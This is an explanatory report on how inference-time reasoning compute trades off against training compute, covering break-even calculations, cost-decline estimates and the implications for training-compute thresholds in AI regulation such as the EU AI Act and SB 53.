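Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, has much longer tasks, in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program with near-perfect test results, a task Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, 100 times AISI's largest budget, but gives scores only at that budget. Some of the original programs were probably also in the models' training data, which may raise the scores.

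## What does the multiplier mean for costs and for rules based on training compute?

Developers pay for a training run once but pay for thinking tokens at every use, so the cheaper way to get a given gain in accuracy depends on how many questions the model will answer. Several governments have used training compute to identify the most capable models, but that measure leaves out all the thinking a model does after its release.

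### When a larger training run pays for itself

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, uses 10^11 parameters for each token and writes 1,000 tokens per query. The developer wants the improvement that ten times the training compute would bring, and can either let the model write 30 times as many tokens or train a new model with 10^26 FLOP. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) assume that model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the new model would have about three times as many parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the options compare as follows.

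| Option | Training FLOP | Tokens per query | FLOP per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, short answers | 10^25 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Original model, long thinking | 10^25 | 30,000 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Larger model, short answers | 10^26 | 1,000 | 6.3 × 10^14 |

The larger model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP more to train and saves about 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP on each query compared with long thinking, so

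break-even = (9 × 10^25) / (5.4 × 10^15) ≈ 17 billion queries

A service that answers a billion queries a day would reach that point in 17 days. One that answers a million a day would need 46 years, so it should use the smaller model with thinking tokens.

An exchange rate of 30 times the tokens for 10 times the training compute is near the favourable end of the plausible range. With an exponent of 0.5, the model would need 100 times as many tokens, and the larger training run would break even after 4.6 billion queries. The calculation also leaves out attention, which adds to the compute that long chains need and so lowers the break-even point. Reasoning training has a smaller effect, since even if it took 20% as much compute as the original run, the break-even point would only drop to about 16 billion queries.

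The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that every query needs a long chain. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a user can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every query. If only one query in ten needs 30,000 tokens, the average falls to 3,900 tokens per query, and the break-even point rises from 17 billion queries to about 610 billion. If fewer than about one query in 13 needs a long chain, the larger model never becomes cheaper.

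Long thinking also reduces the number of tasks that chips can handle. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times the compute, the chips that trained a model can serve only 1% as many tasks when it is ready. He expects this to change an industry that has worked like software, with large development costs and low costs for each additional customer. Users with more money can also get better answers. When he wrote, OpenAI was charging ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

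### Does the cost of thinking last?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models use longer outputs, so developers and users have to pay for its benefits each time they use the model. In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that the cost of each use can be significant at first, but doubts it will stay that way, because reaching a given score soon becomes much cheaper.

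Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used only about 5 million, a nearly ninefold reduction. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only roughly threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's "very roughly" estimated overall trend of 5 to 10 times a year.

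Some of the saving comes from cheaper tokens, because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and find ways to generate text with less computation and memory. Newer models can also reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But according to the newsletter, models may have a minimum useful size, and small models trained on larger ones' output tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

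Falling costs make the larger training run harder to justify. If the number of queries stays constant and the saving on each one shrinks tenfold a year, the larger model can never save more than about five months' worth at the initial rate (1/ln(10) is 0.43 years), however long it stays in use. To recover the cost of its training, it would have to answer at least 39 billion queries a year, or 106 million a day, so the service with a million queries a day would never break even.

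Several researchers have measured the fall in more detail.

- Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that models used on each test by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy.
- Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills, as the Portuguese technology site Pplware describes in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.
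- Portilla's analysis for MIRI used the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared list prices per token across all the models on sale, adjusting for their estimated capability.

| Source | What the price buys | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times |
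| Emberson and Roodman | A fixed score, over five tests | 13 times |
| MIRI | A fixed score on the Intelligence Index | 73 times (median) |
| Zhu | A token from a model of fixed capability | 1.7 times |

These figures are less precise than they look. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5 times. On SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold fall, but they had too little data to be sure that costs fell at all. The 73-fold figure is a median over several score levels. A weighted average of the same trends gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without the score level that o1 distorts.

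The rate also depends on how new the capability is. Pplware reports that the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates compound to a 75-fold fall and a little under a fivefold fall. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. Some of the fall may therefore reflect shrinking profits rather than cheaper computation. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps margins low. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

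Zhu's figure is much lower because it covers the whole market, including buyers who don't switch to the cheapest adequate model. It is also a price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. The price of a completed task would be more useful, but Zhu found no reliable evidence that it had fallen. Zhu reported a decline in the first version of the paper but withdrew that claim in the November 2026 version. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months too. Every estimate of the trend was compatible with either a rise or a fall. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

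Meanwhile, the best available score has become more expensive to reach. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading model on each of their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The questions stayed the same, so larger tasks can't explain the increase. Among the most cost-efficient models, GPQA Diamond scores improved by 1.30 in log-odds per year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of the run held constant. About half of the progress on that test was therefore associated with higher spending. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests.

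Epoch AI is therefore right about a company with a fixed task, which will soon pay little for the thinking it needs. Ord's concern applies to anyone who always wants the best model. But training has recurring costs for that user too, because developers train new models every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but this lowers the price of training and thinking equally, so the break-even point doesn't change.

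### A model below the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra obligations on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, together with a company's revenue, to decide which firms must meet its transparency requirements. Training compute is a convenient measure because it is a single number and more of it has generally produced more capable models.

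Consider a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU threshold. If reasoning gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 10, it scores like an ordinary model that took

3 × 10^24 × 10 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

which is three times the threshold. The same holds for any model above 10^24 FLOP. To cover the same level of performance as it did for ordinary models, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24.

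However, reasoning also improves the models above the threshold. If it multiplied every model's effective training compute by 10, their order would stay the same and the threshold would still pick out the strongest, but the models below it would be more capable than it was meant to allow. Ordinary progress in algorithms has the same effect. If Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year is right, a one-off tenfold gain from reasoning weakens the threshold about as much as a year of that progress. The gain on mathematics and science questions may also be quite different from the gain in the abilities that worry regulators.

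Ansari (2026) makes the stronger claim in *Beyond Training* that extra inference could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. That requires a multiplier of 100, at the top of the range Ho and Berg found for reasoning models. Ansari also lists other ways to stay below a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or reusing parts of one. Those involve some additional training, whereas longer thinking needs none once a model has learned to reason.

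### What counts as training compute?

Whether a reasoning model crosses a threshold also depends on which computations count. According to Ord, inference used to improve a model during training counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act. On that reading, the total includes the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning and the text a developer generates to train a new model.

Even with the higher estimate of its reinforcement learning compute, DeepSeek-R1's total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. For Grok 4, Ord estimates that compute after pre-training alone was about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

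Distillation is harder to account for. Training s1 on Gemini's reasoning, for example, took a tiny fraction of the compute that went into either model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that this kind of training can be extremely efficient, and that it lets a small model gain an ability without repeating the training run that first produced it. A regulator who counts only the small model's own compute will miss most of what made it capable.

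Thinking after release doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. Ansari reviews the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that none places any obligation on inference. In the break-even example, the original model would have used 10^26 FLOP, ten times its training compute, on its 17 billion long answers, and none of it would have counted toward the threshold.

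Developers may also use a model internally before they release it. Ord says the EU threshold only requires oversight once a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis that concludes the Act applies to systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that it is unclear how the Act's obligations would work for inference.

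Enforcement could become harder too. Some proposals rely on chips or data centres to distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this works only while the two patterns stay distinct, which they may not. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model must run inference to generate the attempts it learns from.

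### From 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

In Ord's main example of how thinking could weaken training-compute thresholds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This implies an exponent of 0.75, slightly above the range that the evidence on reasoning models supports. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase in thinking would make the model perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and with 0.25, like one trained with only 10^25. All three figures assume that accuracy keeps rising throughout the 10,000-fold increase. Ord accepts that current methods often level off before then, but expects companies to keep finding ways past these plateaus.

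The compute needed would not stop someone with only a few tasks. By the square-root rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would use about 3 × 10^10 parameters per token. If it normally wrote 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as many would be 10 million, which would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per task, not counting attention. A thousand such tasks would take less than a thousandth of the compute used in training. This is why Ord thinks longer thinking could increase the danger from someone who steals a model's weights to get, for example, information about chemical or biological weapons. Stolen weights become less valuable to a thief who wants to run the model on a large scale, because most of the cost is in the thinking.

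MIRI has a particular interest in this argument because its Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight above 10^22. The agreement would also ban post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, above 10^23. In a reply to Ord, Portilla concludes that such thresholds are still useful. MIRI published the reply in August 2026 as one fellow's work and not necessarily its own view. Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher for any given number of thinking tokens, and that in every half-year of releases he examined, scores levelled off as thinking tokens increased. The best results therefore need both training compute and compute for thinking.

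On the rate of exchange itself, the two hardly disagree. MIRI's figure is 25 times the inference for each factor of 10 in training. Applied three times, to get from 10^24 to 10^27, that is

25 × 25 × 25 ≈ 16,000

which is close to Ord's 10,000. With the factor of 14 that follows from Portilla's own token counts, the result is only about 3,000. Their disagreement is really about whether a model can keep improving for that long.

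Portilla's evidence on this point is suggestive but not strong. Each of his curves mixes different models, so a flat stretch may mean only that the models that produce the most tokens are not the best ones. He also finds that the number of tokens at the highest score has generally grown over time, which supports Ord's expectation. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which can keep raising coverage over thousands of attempts and which MIRI's article lists as future work.

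Ord's other concern is that developers could use long thinking to train better models. A model would think at length to produce good answers, a new model would learn to give those answers directly, and the cycle would repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Ord says it is not at all clear that this would work for language models, and notes that no company had visibly succeeded with it.

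Portilla thinks this is the harder problem for thresholds, because the cost of generating good reasoning is falling so quickly. If generating the text counts toward training compute, a long series of such cycles would cross a threshold, but a short one might not. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training is close to the lower estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-reasoning needed less than a thousandth of that.

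Ord doesn't propose abandoning thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still take a lot of compute to train. One possible change is a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to think at length. He worries that this would blur a rule whose main advantage is its clarity. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the AI Act's code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. SB 53 doesn't allow for such a change.

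However, capability tests need a generous token budget, because a model that runs out of tokens partway through a long task will seem unable to do it.
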